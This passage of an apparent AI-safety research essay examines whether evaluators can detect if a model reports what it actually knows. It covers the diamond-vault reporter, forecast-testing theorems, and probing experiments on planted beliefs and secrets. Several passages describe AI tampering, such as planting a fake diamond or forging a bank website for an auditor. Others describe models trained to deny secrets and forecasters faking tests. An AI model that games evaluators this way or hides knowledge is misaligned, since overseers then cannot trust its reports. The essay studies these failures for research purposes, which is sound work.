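Harris and colleagues extend this idea with evaluation-conditioned training. During training, they tell the model how good the evaluator is. They then ask it to behave as it would for a better evaluator than any used in training.

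In their experiment with one-digit sums, the training prompts put the evaluator's suggestibility between 33% and 100%, and the test prompt put it at 0%. The model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the percentage, for accepting one. Attaching the percentages at random gave no improvement, so the extra text alone doesn't explain why the model accepted fewer wrong sums.

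But the reward was misleading only when the percentage was above about 67, where accepting a wrong sum earned more reward than rejecting it. Below that, the correct answer earned more, so the model only had to continue a pattern it had seen between 33% and 67%. Harris and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to keep by testing it at about 17%, which is inside the range they had withheld from training.

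Their other experiment had no correct examples. They trained a model on political texts written from four slanted perspectives, each with a matching label, and then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator. An automated grader rated 64.8% of its answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model had scored 82.0% before training on the slanted texts, so the labels prevented only part of the drop. The grader was from the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts, and may have favoured that model's style.

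For the SmartVault, the label might read "the evaluator notices every theft". Harris and colleagues discuss how this could fail if the model treats a label as a clue to who is really evaluating it, and so ignores a description of an evaluator who doesn't exist. They think the model would take such a label seriously to some extent, but they are unsure. Neither of their experiments involved a fact about the world that was hidden from the people training the model.

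### Delays, missing answers and wrong ones

A late check can't do everything an immediate one does. In Schnorr's protocol, someone who extracts the exponent 6 finds out at once that it is wrong and can try again. If thieves take the diamond on Monday and the owner opens the vault a month later, penalizing the reporter for its wrong answer may improve its future answers, but the owner has already relied on Monday's answer.

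Roger and colleagues expect that people will usually need to know the consequences of an AI system's actions within about a week to train the system on them. If a single action could cause a disaster, learning its consequences afterward is too late, even within a week. They suggest having the system predict the measurements before it acts, and checking the predicted measurements for signs of tampering. The owner would then have to rely on the tampering detector, because no later answer could correct it in time.

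Some questions never get an answer, like whether a robber would have got in last winter through an unlocked door. Nobody can penalize the reporter for a wrong answer to these, so a reporter that only maximizes its score has no reason to prefer one answer to another. If it can tell which thefts nobody will ever discover, it can report those diamonds as safe without penalty. Friedl and colleagues make the same point in their formal model, where the reward can't depend directly on anything the evaluator doesn't observe. They also doubt that people will ever be able to observe all the facts of interest.

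When an answer does arrive, it may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket has repeatedly settled bets incorrectly, and that an automated method for settling questions was wrong 1–5% of the time. Random errors do limited harm. If 5% of answers are randomly reversed, a forecaster who is 99% sure gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 94%.

Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the reporter believes with 70% probability that a thief has replaced the diamond with a copy, but the copy is so good that the reporter sees only a 10% chance that the owner's inspection will reveal a theft. Its expected penalty is 0.45 if it reports 70% and 0.09 if it reports 10%. The Brier score still rewards an honest forecast of what the inspection will find, but the owner asked about the diamond itself.

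The reporter may also be able to influence the outcome. If it believes an event is 70% likely, its lowest expected penalty is 0.21. If it can make the event certain, it can report 100% and get a penalty of 0. A system that runs the vault and is optimizing its score could therefore predict that the inspection will find a diamond, and put a convincing copy on the pedestal. The stories in Roger and colleagues' benchmark include a similar case, in which an AI with a profit target forges the bank's website for the auditor. Even the ground-truth labels in that data set come from another model, because the researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether the money was really there.

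### From resolved to unresolved questions

Late answers can help rule out a human simulator, which is one clear advantage over the labels that people can give today. Suppose the footage of twenty vaults looks normal, but the owner later finds that thieves had emptied all of them. A human simulator would have reported that all twenty diamonds were safe. If the reporter said that all twenty were gone, and also answered correctly about hundreds of untouched vaults, the owner can be confident that it isn't just imitating a person who watches the footage.

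It may, however, be imitating a person who opens the vault. Such a reporter gives the answer that a later inspection would give, so it differs from the direct translator only if the inspection would be wrong or if the theft involves something that no inspection could find. Friedl and colleagues call training ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that training covers. Answers revealed later remove one such ambiguity, but they leave the one between translating directly and predicting what an inspection would find.

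A defender of late answers could reply that every prediction about a new case goes beyond past cases. Engineers trust a method of building bridges because earlier bridges have stood, although nobody has tested the next one. A reporter that has been right about many withheld facts has earned some trust in the same way. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't contradict this, because it shows only that training can't guarantee an honest agent and gives no probability of failure.

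How much trust it has earned depends on why the remaining questions are unresolved. A random sample is good evidence about vaults that the owner simply had no time to open. The record is much weaker evidence if a vault's contents remain unknown because the theft was too skilful to discover. Suppose she considers it equally likely that her reporter is a direct translator or an imitator of inspections. Both would answer 1,000 correctly resolved questions in the same way, so after 1,000 successes she should still consider them equally likely. (She should also remember that, according to some theorems, a forecaster can pass certain tests without knowing anything.)

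To do better, she needs evidence about which kind of reporter training tends to produce. Experiments with withheld truth provide some, because they show whether a method trained on what an evaluator can see also gets the hidden part right. Results so far are mixed. Roger and colleagues' best technique worked well on one of four data sets, worked partly on two, and failed on the last. In the experiment with sums, six of Harris and colleagues' nine training runs succeeded. More successes, in more realistic settings, would make it reasonable to expect honest answers about thefts that nobody can detect. But experimenters can only withhold facts they know, so their experiments can't include tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

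## Can a test of predictions show that a forecaster knows?

Statisticians and economists have studied a general version of the owner's problem since the 1980s. Every evening, a forecaster announces the probability that it will rain the next day. A tester who knows nothing about the weather records the forecasts and the outcomes, and eventually passes or fails him. She wants a test that passes forecasters who know the process behind the weather and fails those who don't.

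### Calibration and how to fake it

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he said 30%, on about 80% of the days for which he said 80%, and so on. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure how far he falls short of this with the calibration score

Σ (share of days with forecast p) × (frequency of rain on those days − p)²,

where the sum runs over all the forecasts p that he uses. The score can expose bad forecasters. Philip Tetlock studied pundits' ten-year forecasts and found that optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. Forecasts like these have a calibration score of (0.15 − 0.65)² = 0.25.

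But suppose that dry and rainy days alternate. Foster and Vohra compare three forecasters, and the Brier score ranks them quite differently from the calibration score:

| Forecasts for dry, rainy, dry, rainy ... | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% ... | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% ... | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% ... | 0 | 0 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated although he has missed the pattern. The second has noticed it, but his calibration is worse.

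In this example the first forecaster is lucky that it rains half the time, but a forecaster doesn't need such luck to be calibrated. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that there is a forecasting method that uses no knowledge of the weather and almost surely achieves calibration in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

The method has to use random choices. For any fixed forecasting rule, there is a sequence of weather in which it rains whenever the forecaster says less than 50% and stays dry otherwise. Each forecast is then at least 50 points away from the frequency of rain on the days he gives it, so his calibration score is at least 0.25. If he draws his forecast at random, the weather can depend on everything he has said before, but not on the draw he is about to make.

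To prove that a suitable lottery exists, Foster and Vohra imagine a game in which the forecaster's opponent, Nature, chooses the weather and tries to make his calibration score high. Suppose first that Nature has to announce her strategy, which may be random. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain for each day and round it to, say, the nearest 10%. His calibration score will be small, and he can reduce it further by rounding more finely over a longer period.

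In reality the forecaster doesn't know Nature's strategy, but by the minimax theorem of game theory he doesn't need to. In a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who can randomise does just as well choosing first as if he knew the other's strategy. So a single lottery over forecasts must keep the expected calibration score low whatever the weather does.

The tester could demand more by checking calibration on selected days. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rainy, rainy, then a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, over the odd days and over the even days. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, which are always rainy. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster can be calibrated under any countable list of rules for selecting days at once, and the list can include every rule that a computer program could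 carry out.

### Sandroni's theorem

Perhaps some test other than calibration would work. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that a very large class of tests has the same weakness. The theorem covers any test that meets two conditions:

- The test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days, and it uses only the announced forecasts and the actual weather.
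- It passes the truth. Whatever process produces the weather, a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

For any such test, there is a randomised forecasting method that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes. The forecaster needs to know the test but nothing about the weather.

Consider a test that lasts ten days, with ε = 5%. If coin tosses decided the weather, all 1,024 sequences would be equally likely and someone who said 50% every day would be right, so the test can fail him on at most 51 sequences. It might fail him on the two alternating sequences and 49 others with a conspicuous pattern. A cleverer forecaster chooses at random between saying 50% and betting on one of these patterns. Sandroni's theorem guarantees that some lottery of this kind passes at least 95% of the time on each of the 1,024 sequences.

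The proof again starts with a game, in which the forecaster wins if he passes the test. If Nature had to announce her strategy first, she might announce a coin toss between an alternating process and a completely random one. A lottery over processes is itself a process, with its own probability of rain for each day given the weather so far. The forecaster can announce those probabilities, and because they are the true ones, he passes with probability at least 1 − ε. A version of the minimax theorem by Ky Fan then shows that he can do as well without knowing Nature's strategy.

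Keeping the test secret may not help either. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice from several known tests. If each of these would pass a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, so would the random mixture, and the theorem applies to it.

Sandroni's theorem doesn't show that an ignorant forecaster can predict well. Suppose thieves have robbed half of all vaults at random, and a reporter says correctly for each of 300 vaults whether the diamond is there. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 2^300. The theorem doesn't apply to a test that demands 300 correct answers, because for some processes even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would fail it. If coin tosses decided the outcomes after the forecasts, for example, that forecaster would say 50% each time and fail.

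The owner can therefore use such a demanding test if she is willing to reject experts on processes that are hard to predict. But she also has to know how hard her cases are. If thieves rob only one vault in a thousand, a reporter that always answers "safe" has a 74% chance of being right about all 300 randomly chosen vaults. Foster and Vohra make a similar point about scoring rules in general. To decide whether a score is good enough, the tester needs to know the best score that the process allows, which requires already knowing something about the process.

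### Ways round the theorem

Much of the later research drops one of Sandroni's conditions. The tester could require the forecaster to give her a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every day after every possible history. She could then use his predictions for weather that never happened. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. For every random method of producing theories, there are sequences of weather on which the method fails.

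A more practical version of the test has to fail a bad theory after finitely many days but can take infinitely long to pass a good one. This resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a theory but never finally confirm it. According to Foster and Vohra, though, the test can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster, and how long depends on the forecaster.

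If a test uses only the actual predictions and outcomes, and not the predictions for imaginary weather, an ignorant expert can again fake his way past it. Shmaya proved this for all Borel tests, a mathematical class broad enough to contain practically any test that someone could write down, including tests that never reach a verdict in finite time.

A more useful approach is to restrict the processes that might produce the outcomes. Suppose everyone knows that each day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others, and the forecaster must name that chance in advance. The tester waits 1,000 days and passes him if the frequency of rain is within five percentage points of his number. A forecaster who knows the chance passes more than 99% of the time. However an ignorant forecaster picks his number, even at random, there is some true chance of rain for which he passes at most about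 one time in ten.

The proof of Sandroni's theorem fails here because a lottery over such processes isn't a process of the same kind. If a coin toss decides whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%, the forecaster can't announce this mixture, since he is allowed only one number. *Testable Forecasts* gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the set of possible processes for a test to separate informed from uninformed forecasters. The best tests compare the forecaster's predictions with those of an imaginary outsider who starts with a probability for each possible process and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

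The tester has to be right about the restriction. For weather, she may have decades of records to support it. The vault's owner would need to know in advance what kinds of theft a powerful AI system might make possible, and she doesn't.

### Comparing two forecasters

She could instead compare several forecasters. Suppose the weather alternates and one forecaster gives each day's actual outcome a probability of 90%. He then gives ten days of weather a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. A rival who says 50% every day gives the same ten days a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The first forecaster's probability is about 357 times as large.

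This comparison is hard to cheat if one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities. On average over the possible outcomes, the ratio of the rival's probability to the informed forecaster's is at most 1, so the chance that the rival comes out ahead by a factor of 100 is at most 1%. If the two make nearly the same forecasts, the ratio stays near 1 and the test can't separate them, but then the rival's forecasts are nearly correct. Al-Najjar and Weinstein used this kind of reasoning in 2008 to build a test that identifies the informed expert within a fixed time. The test doesn't require prior knowledge of the process or predictions for imaginary weather.

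The same year, Feinberg and Stewart proposed another comparison, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others made a particular forecast. If rainy and dry days alternate, someone who says 50% every day fails this test when a rival knows the pattern, because it rains on every day for which the rival said 100%.

Foster and Vohra mention two limits to comparing forecasters. If a forecaster knows how his rival will forecast and how the tester will compare them, the comparison is another known test, so Sandroni's theorem applies again. If none of the forecasters knows the process, the tester can't find this out by comparing them. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that ignorant forecasters can then independently produce false forecasts that pass, however the data turn out.

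The tester may only need to find the better of two forecasters, rather than an expert. *Comparing sequential forecasters* gives a way to estimate the difference between their average scores as the data arrive, and the tester can stop at any time without invalidating the result. The method assumes nothing about the distribution of the outcomes. But if both forecasters are human simulators, it only finds the better of the two.

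### Forecasters with limited computing power

Sandroni's proof shows that a suitable lottery exists but puts no limit on the computation needed to find it. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, asked what happens if the forecaster is an algorithm with limited running time.

Their first result is that for any forecasting algorithm, there is a somewhat more complex test that it can't cheat. The test runs the algorithm to construct a sequence of weather to which the algorithm gives a probability of at most one half each day. If the actual weather differs from this sequence, everyone passes. If it matches, only forecasters who gave the whole sequence a probability of at least ε pass. A true expert fails only if the sequence occurs and its true probability is below ε, so he fails with probability less than ε. But the algorithm fails whenever the sequence occurs, provided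 there are enough days for the probability it gave the whole sequence to fall below ε.

Their second result is more surprising, because the test is very simple. A record of wet and dry days can be read as a string of 1s and 0s, which might spell out in binary the number 8051 followed by its factors, 97 and 83. If the record is not a correct factorization, every forecaster passes. If it is, a forecaster fails if the probability he gave to the digits of the factors, after the number had appeared, is below ε, say 5%.

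An expert who announces the true probabilities will also rarely fail this test, because if the correct factors have a probability below 5%, they will follow the number less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who can pass on every sequence, however, has to give the correct factors a probability of at least 5% for whatever number appears. Anyone can then use his forecasts to find the factors by drawing digits at random with the probabilities he announces, multiplying the resulting factors, and trying again if the product is wrong. This takes at most 20 attempts on average. For large numbers, nobody knows how to find the factors efficiently on an ordinary computer, so no known efficient forecaster can pass the test on every sequence.

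Fortnow and Vohra's argument treats the forecaster as a prover and his forecasts as input to an extractor. Both the test and the repeated draws rely on the usual check for factors. They strengthened the result with a test based on Shamir's proof system for PSPACE problems. An ignorant forecaster who passes that test could replace the powerful prover in Shamir's system.

Fortnow and Vohra concluded that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. One could object that real weather doesn't produce the factors of large numbers. They reply that Nature doesn't have to be complicated, since it only has to pick two large primes and output their product, then the primes. But the example still depends on outcomes that contain the solution to a hard problem.

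Cheating is easy again if Nature is simple in a stronger sense. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, proved that if Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, a completely uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that passes the truth. The two results are consistent if "polynomial-time" here means that one can compute the probability of rain efficiently from the weather so far. Nature's algorithm for printing primes doesn't meet that condition, because it prints the product of the primes without showing the primes themselves, and nobody knows an efficient way to predict what comes next from the product alone.

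So a limit on computing power prevents some cheating, but the tester can't rely on it. Hu and Shmaya note in *Expressible inspections* (2013) that polynomial-time algorithms can manipulate calibration tests, which are among the most widely used tests. In their 2011 survey, Foster and Vohra advise scepticism when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. A large AI model that passes a calibration test fits this description, although its forecasts may still be good.

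### Outcome indistinguishability

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) want predictions that nobody can refute with the available data and computing power. They don't try to find out whether a forecaster knows the true probabilities.

Their predictor gives each case i a probability p(i), such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. A distinguisher A, which plays the role of an auditor, receives a case with an outcome. Either the outcome o is the real one, or a computer has drawn a substitute o′ with the predicted probability p(i). The distinguisher outputs 1 or 0. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a given class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, if every A in the class satisfies

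|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, o′) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose thieves have robbed half of all vaults, and a predictor assigns each vault a 50% probability of having been robbed. Ten percent of the vaults are near the harbour, and thieves have robbed 80% of those. A distinguisher that outputs 1 only for robbed vaults near the harbour outputs 1 with probability 0.08 on the real data and 0.05 on the simulated data. If ε is 0.01, the predictor fails, because the difference is 0.03.

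Suppose the robbed vaults have nothing in common that an efficient procedure could detect. Then no efficient distinguisher can tell the real list of robbed vaults from a list made by tossing coins, and a predictor that assigns 50% to every vault passes the test. But each diamond is either there or gone, so the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, and the prediction is off by 50 percentage points for every vault.

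Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for an auditor. She may see only cases and outcomes, see the prediction for each case as well, get the predictor's output for any case she chooses, or read its code. They prove that at every level some predictor passes the audit, and that its size has a limit that doesn't depend on how complicated Nature is.

The proof builds the predictor by starting with any predictor and looking for a distinguisher in the class that succeeds against it. If there is one, the proof corrects the predictions in the direction the distinguisher reveals, which brings them closer to the true probabilities. This repeats until no distinguisher succeeds, which takes at most on the order of 1/ε² corrections. The predictions may still be far from the true probabilities when the procedure stops. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that one can therefore learn "an *incorrect*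 model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

Tests can be much harder to pass if the auditor can ask the predictor about any case, because she can then use its answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. Suppose the easy questions are about how many groups of three points in a network are all connected to one another, and the hard ones are about how many groups of four are. The auditor counts the groups of three herself in some cases to make sure that the predictor gets them right. To check an answer about groups of four, she asks the predictor how many fully connected groups of three there are among each point's neighbours. She then only has to add these numbers and divide by four, without counting any more groups herself.

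 She can then check groups of five with the answers about groups of four, and so on up.

A predictor that passes all these tests must get even the hardest counts right in most cases. Under a common assumption about how long such counting takes, Dwork and colleagues conclude that some predictors must be far slower than the auditors who test them. They see this as a reason to let auditors query the risk scores that courts use, instead of giving them only a list of past predictions.

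The ladder works because arithmetic connects each count to the easier counts, and because the auditor can do the first step herself. The vault's owner has no formula for deriving one vault's contents from a reporter's answers about other vaults.

The auditor's information matters as much as her computing power. Dwork and colleagues give the example of DNA, which identifies almost every person uniquely but doesn't determine whether someone will repay a loan. A predictor that gives everyone the average chance of repayment may pass every test based on DNA and then fail once the auditor obtains bank records. It then needs new corrections, even though the borrowers haven't changed.

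### Passing a test and holding a witness

Chung and colleagues describe forecast tests in the language of interactive proofs. A test is complete if informed forecasters pass and sound if uninformed ones usually fail. Schnorr's protocol achieves both for provers with limited computing power, because the public key determines the right exponent before the conversation starts. Sandroni's tester has no equivalent of a public key. She must accept the correct forecasts for every possible process, and an ignorant forecaster can exploit this tolerance. The factoring test is sound against efficient forecasters because it relies on a relation between a number and its factors that doesn't depend on who is forecasting.

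Passing a cryptographic proof of knowledge isn't conclusive by itself either, since the impostor in the Schnorr example passes one time in eleven. The witness is conclusive, because no stronger test or faster computer will change the fact that 83 divides 8051.

A forecaster's record doesn't show that the forecaster knows the answer in any single case. If a forecaster has satisfied every auditor in some class and gives a particular vault a 50% chance of being empty, the owner can open it and find out whether the diamond is there. But neither result would show that the forecast was wrong or that the forecaster knew anything about that vault.

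## Can one test what a model believes rather than what is true?

Opening the vault shows whether a probe's answer was true, but not whether the model believed it. To test whether a probe reads beliefs, a researcher needs cases where she can establish what the model believes without relying on the probe. She can plant a belief through training and check whether the probe detects it. Or she can test whether a belief attributed to the model predicts its behaviour, and whether changing that belief inside the model changes the behaviour to match.

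### Right answers for Alice, wrong ones for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used training to give models the knowledge they would then try to elicit. They trained each model to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high, or placing a city in the northern hemisphere because it lay east of Greenwich. They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each pairing of eight language models with twelve sets of questions.

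A model that answers correctly for Alice can evidently work out the right answer. Mallen and colleagues tested whether its activations still contain the right answer when it answers wrongly for Bob. They trained linear probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output differ for Bob but are almost always the same for Alice, so a probe trained on her questions could learn to read either one.

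In the middle layers of the network, most probes kept to the correct answer. In the hardest test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one:

| Probe | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's wrong answers | 0.53 |
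| Best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Trained and tested on Alice's questions, with correct answers | 0.87 |

The best probe therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. When the questions weren't harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

In later layers, probes sometimes followed Bob's wrong answers, and no one could have detected this without the correct answers to Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on Alice's questions as it does at the best layer. This rule needs no answers to Bob's questions. But they proposed it partly because the middle layers had done best in their experiments, so the figures above may slightly overstate how well it works.

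They also built an alarm that flags suspicious answers without correcting them. It measures how far the probes' outputs across all layers lie from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. The alarm did worse on sets of questions where the model had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so it seems to respond at least partly to the mistakes and not just to Bob's name.

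In all these tests, the answer the probe should find is also the true one, so a probe that reported the truth regardless of what the model believed would have got a perfect score.

### Secrets that a model uses and denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts that nothing outside the model makes true. They trained one model on 500 user questions, paired with answers that always suited a woman but never mentioned her gender. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. A second model gave hints about a secret word without printing it, and a third followed coded instructions but refused to decode them.

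Before trying to extract a secret, the researchers checked that the model used it. They asked the first model questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender. The model did about as well as an ordinary model whose prompt stated the gender.

A smaller language model then had to guess each secret using various tools. For the most effective one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model continue. With this and a similar method, the smaller model correctly guessed the gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time, although the secret word was harder to guess.

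Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the activations from that run may not contain it. A probe's failure to detect the secret is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can separate what a model believes from what is true by training it on something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents from an imaginary world in which people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained another model on these documents. If that model now believes the false figure, a probe for its beliefs should output 450, and a probe that outputs 350 has failed to measure the belief, even though 350 is the correct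 temperature.

But does the model believe it? Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth in three ways:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness* is whether it keeps to the fact under pressure. In one test, the prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer by common sense.
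- *Internal representation* is whether the activations for the false fact resemble those for ordinary true statements.

By these measures, training on documents often worked. The models defended their false facts in debates with a second model, and longer reasoning made little difference. Results were mixed for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

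For comparison, the researchers gave a model the false fact in a persuasive prompt, without training. This model also used the fact in its work, but it often gave the fact up when challenged. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the false facts as true in both cases, so a probe that detects only what a model treats as true for the moment would pass the test of internal representation. Finding out what the model will still maintain under questioning also requires the other tests.

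A stricter probe had the opposite problem. Slocum and colleagues planted twenty false facts and twenty true ones in a smaller model, then searched its activations for any direction that separated true statements from false ones across many subjects. They found one for most of the false facts. The probe missed only the most plausible ones, which were about recent events. The model may have secretly disbelieved the others, or the probe may have picked up a difference in style, since the synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does. Slocum and colleagues write that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief."

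### Training a model to pass the test

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any false fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. Their main measure is the belief rate, the share of replies in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning that the prompt supplied it. Training on documents about many false facts raised the belief rate for new false facts. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

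The model still sometimes referred to "the provided facts" in its reasoning, so the researchers rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning that it had been provided. The belief rate rose further. But they warn that a high rate may no longer reflect a deep belief, because they had now trained the model on almost exactly what the rate measures. The model may have learned only to avoid mentioning where the fact came from.

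They therefore also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's activations while it answered. These words were prominent in the original model when the marked fact was false, but in the trained models the readings for false and true facts were similar. This supports the claim that the trained models weren't internally rejecting the false facts, and it is better evidence because nobody had trained the models against this measure. However, when users pushed back, these models gave up their facts more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

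Training doesn't spoil the check in Schnorr's protocol in this way. If someone trained a machine to output a number w that satisfies 2^w = 13 modulo 23, any output that passed the check would be a correct exponent, however the machine had learned to produce it.

### Is a planted belief like an ordinary one?

A probe that finds planted beliefs may not find those that a model acquired in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference between the two versions' activations revealed the subject, even on random web text unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to this information was more than twice as good at identifying the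 general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over thirty times better at identifying specific details.

A tool that looks for hidden knowledge may therefore succeed in experiments because the training left traces in everything the model does. In an earlier version of Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, methods that read the activations worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. The advantage disappeared after they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. Minder and colleagues also find that mixing in unrelated text removes most of the traces, although it can make the model learn the planted fact less well. They can't exclude other artefacts.

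The method of planting also matters. In most of their experiments, Mallen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. When they retrained the whole network instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap in the hardest test, compared with 76% for the same models when only the added weights were trained. The drop is modest, but ordinary training changes the whole network using far more text. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that secrets which arise in such training would be spread more widely through the network and harder to extract.

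The argument is also circular. Researchers plant beliefs because they have no independent way of telling what a model believes, but checking whether the planting worked requires testing what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that these tests are essentially the ones researchers would have to use on any other model. Planting does give them a definite hypothesis, which makes the tests easier to design, but the hypothesis may still be false.

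### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Smith and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. For example, if a hungry dog goes to the kitchen table whenever someone leaves a sausage there, it makes sense to say the dog believes there is food on the table.

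The inference works because we know roughly what dogs want. With language models, people are unsure about both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A chat model also does little except talk, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which statement it believes. A system that can act provides more evidence. If the vault's AI reports that the diamond is safe while it sends guards to chase a van, its actions suggest that it believes otherwise.

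Lie detectors need evidence of what a model believes, because a statement is a lie only if the model believes something else. Researchers often ask a model a question in a neutral prompt, ask it again in a prompt that tempts it to lie, and label a changed answer as a lie. But the second prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise afterward. By contrast, when a test prompt gave Gemini a character to play, such as a secret service agent, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

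They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just obeying instructions. The quirky models raise a similar problem. Training may have taught a model to give Bob answers that it represents as wrong, or to represent a different answer as right when Bob's name appears. Mallen and colleagues' probe results support the first explanation, at least in the middle layers.

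Behaviour also can't settle every detail of a belief. Smith and colleagues describe someone who says that he left his keycard at home. His behaviour may fit several more specific beliefs, such as that it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in his coat, and there may be no further fact about which one he holds. This vagueness matters less for a claim about the diamond, because believing it is in the vault and believing it is gone usually lead to very different actions.

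### Changing the board inside a network

Beyond observing behaviour, one can change a supposed belief and see what happens. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and turn over discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained a probe to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

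The list of moves and the rules determine the position exactly, so a short program can replay any game and check this probe's output against the result, square by square. In the terms of NP relations, the list of moves is the input x and the position is the witness.

A correct readout shows that the activations contain the position, but the model might not use it. To test this, the researchers altered the activations until the probe read a different colour on one square, and then let the model continue. If the model used this representation, it should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions differed from those moves by about 0.1 moves on average, compared with about 2.7 without the alteration. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have been recalling games from its training.

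The second test also has a check, because the rules determine the legal moves on any board, real or imagined. This test can separate belief from truth. Suppose the model loses track of a disc and predicts an illegal move. If that move would be legal on the board the probe reads, the probe has probably found the model's mistaken belief. A check against the real board would count that readout as an error.

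The first simple probes did poorly at telling black discs from white ones, so Li and colleagues needed a more complicated probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that a linear probe works very well for telling whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. The model represented discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. Researchers could notice and correct this mismatch because they had the right answer for every square. In the diamond case, nobody knows whether the predictor represents the world in a similarly unexpected way.

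### When the extractor works out the answer itself

8051 is easy to factor, so an extractor can find the factor 83 without the prover's help. By the cryptographic definition, every prover therefore knows a factor of 8051. This is harmless, because anyone could have found the factor. But if a probe computes an answer itself, a researcher using it would attribute the probe's answer to the model as a belief.

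In Othello, for example, the activations of even an untrained network usually preserve information about the moves it has received. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover the moves, replay the game and output the correct position, although the network had never computed it. Li and colleagues therefore also tried their probes on an untrained network, where they did far worse. Cywiński and colleagues similarly applied their tools to the original model, before it had learned a secret, and the output generally didn't help the guesser. The exception was the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

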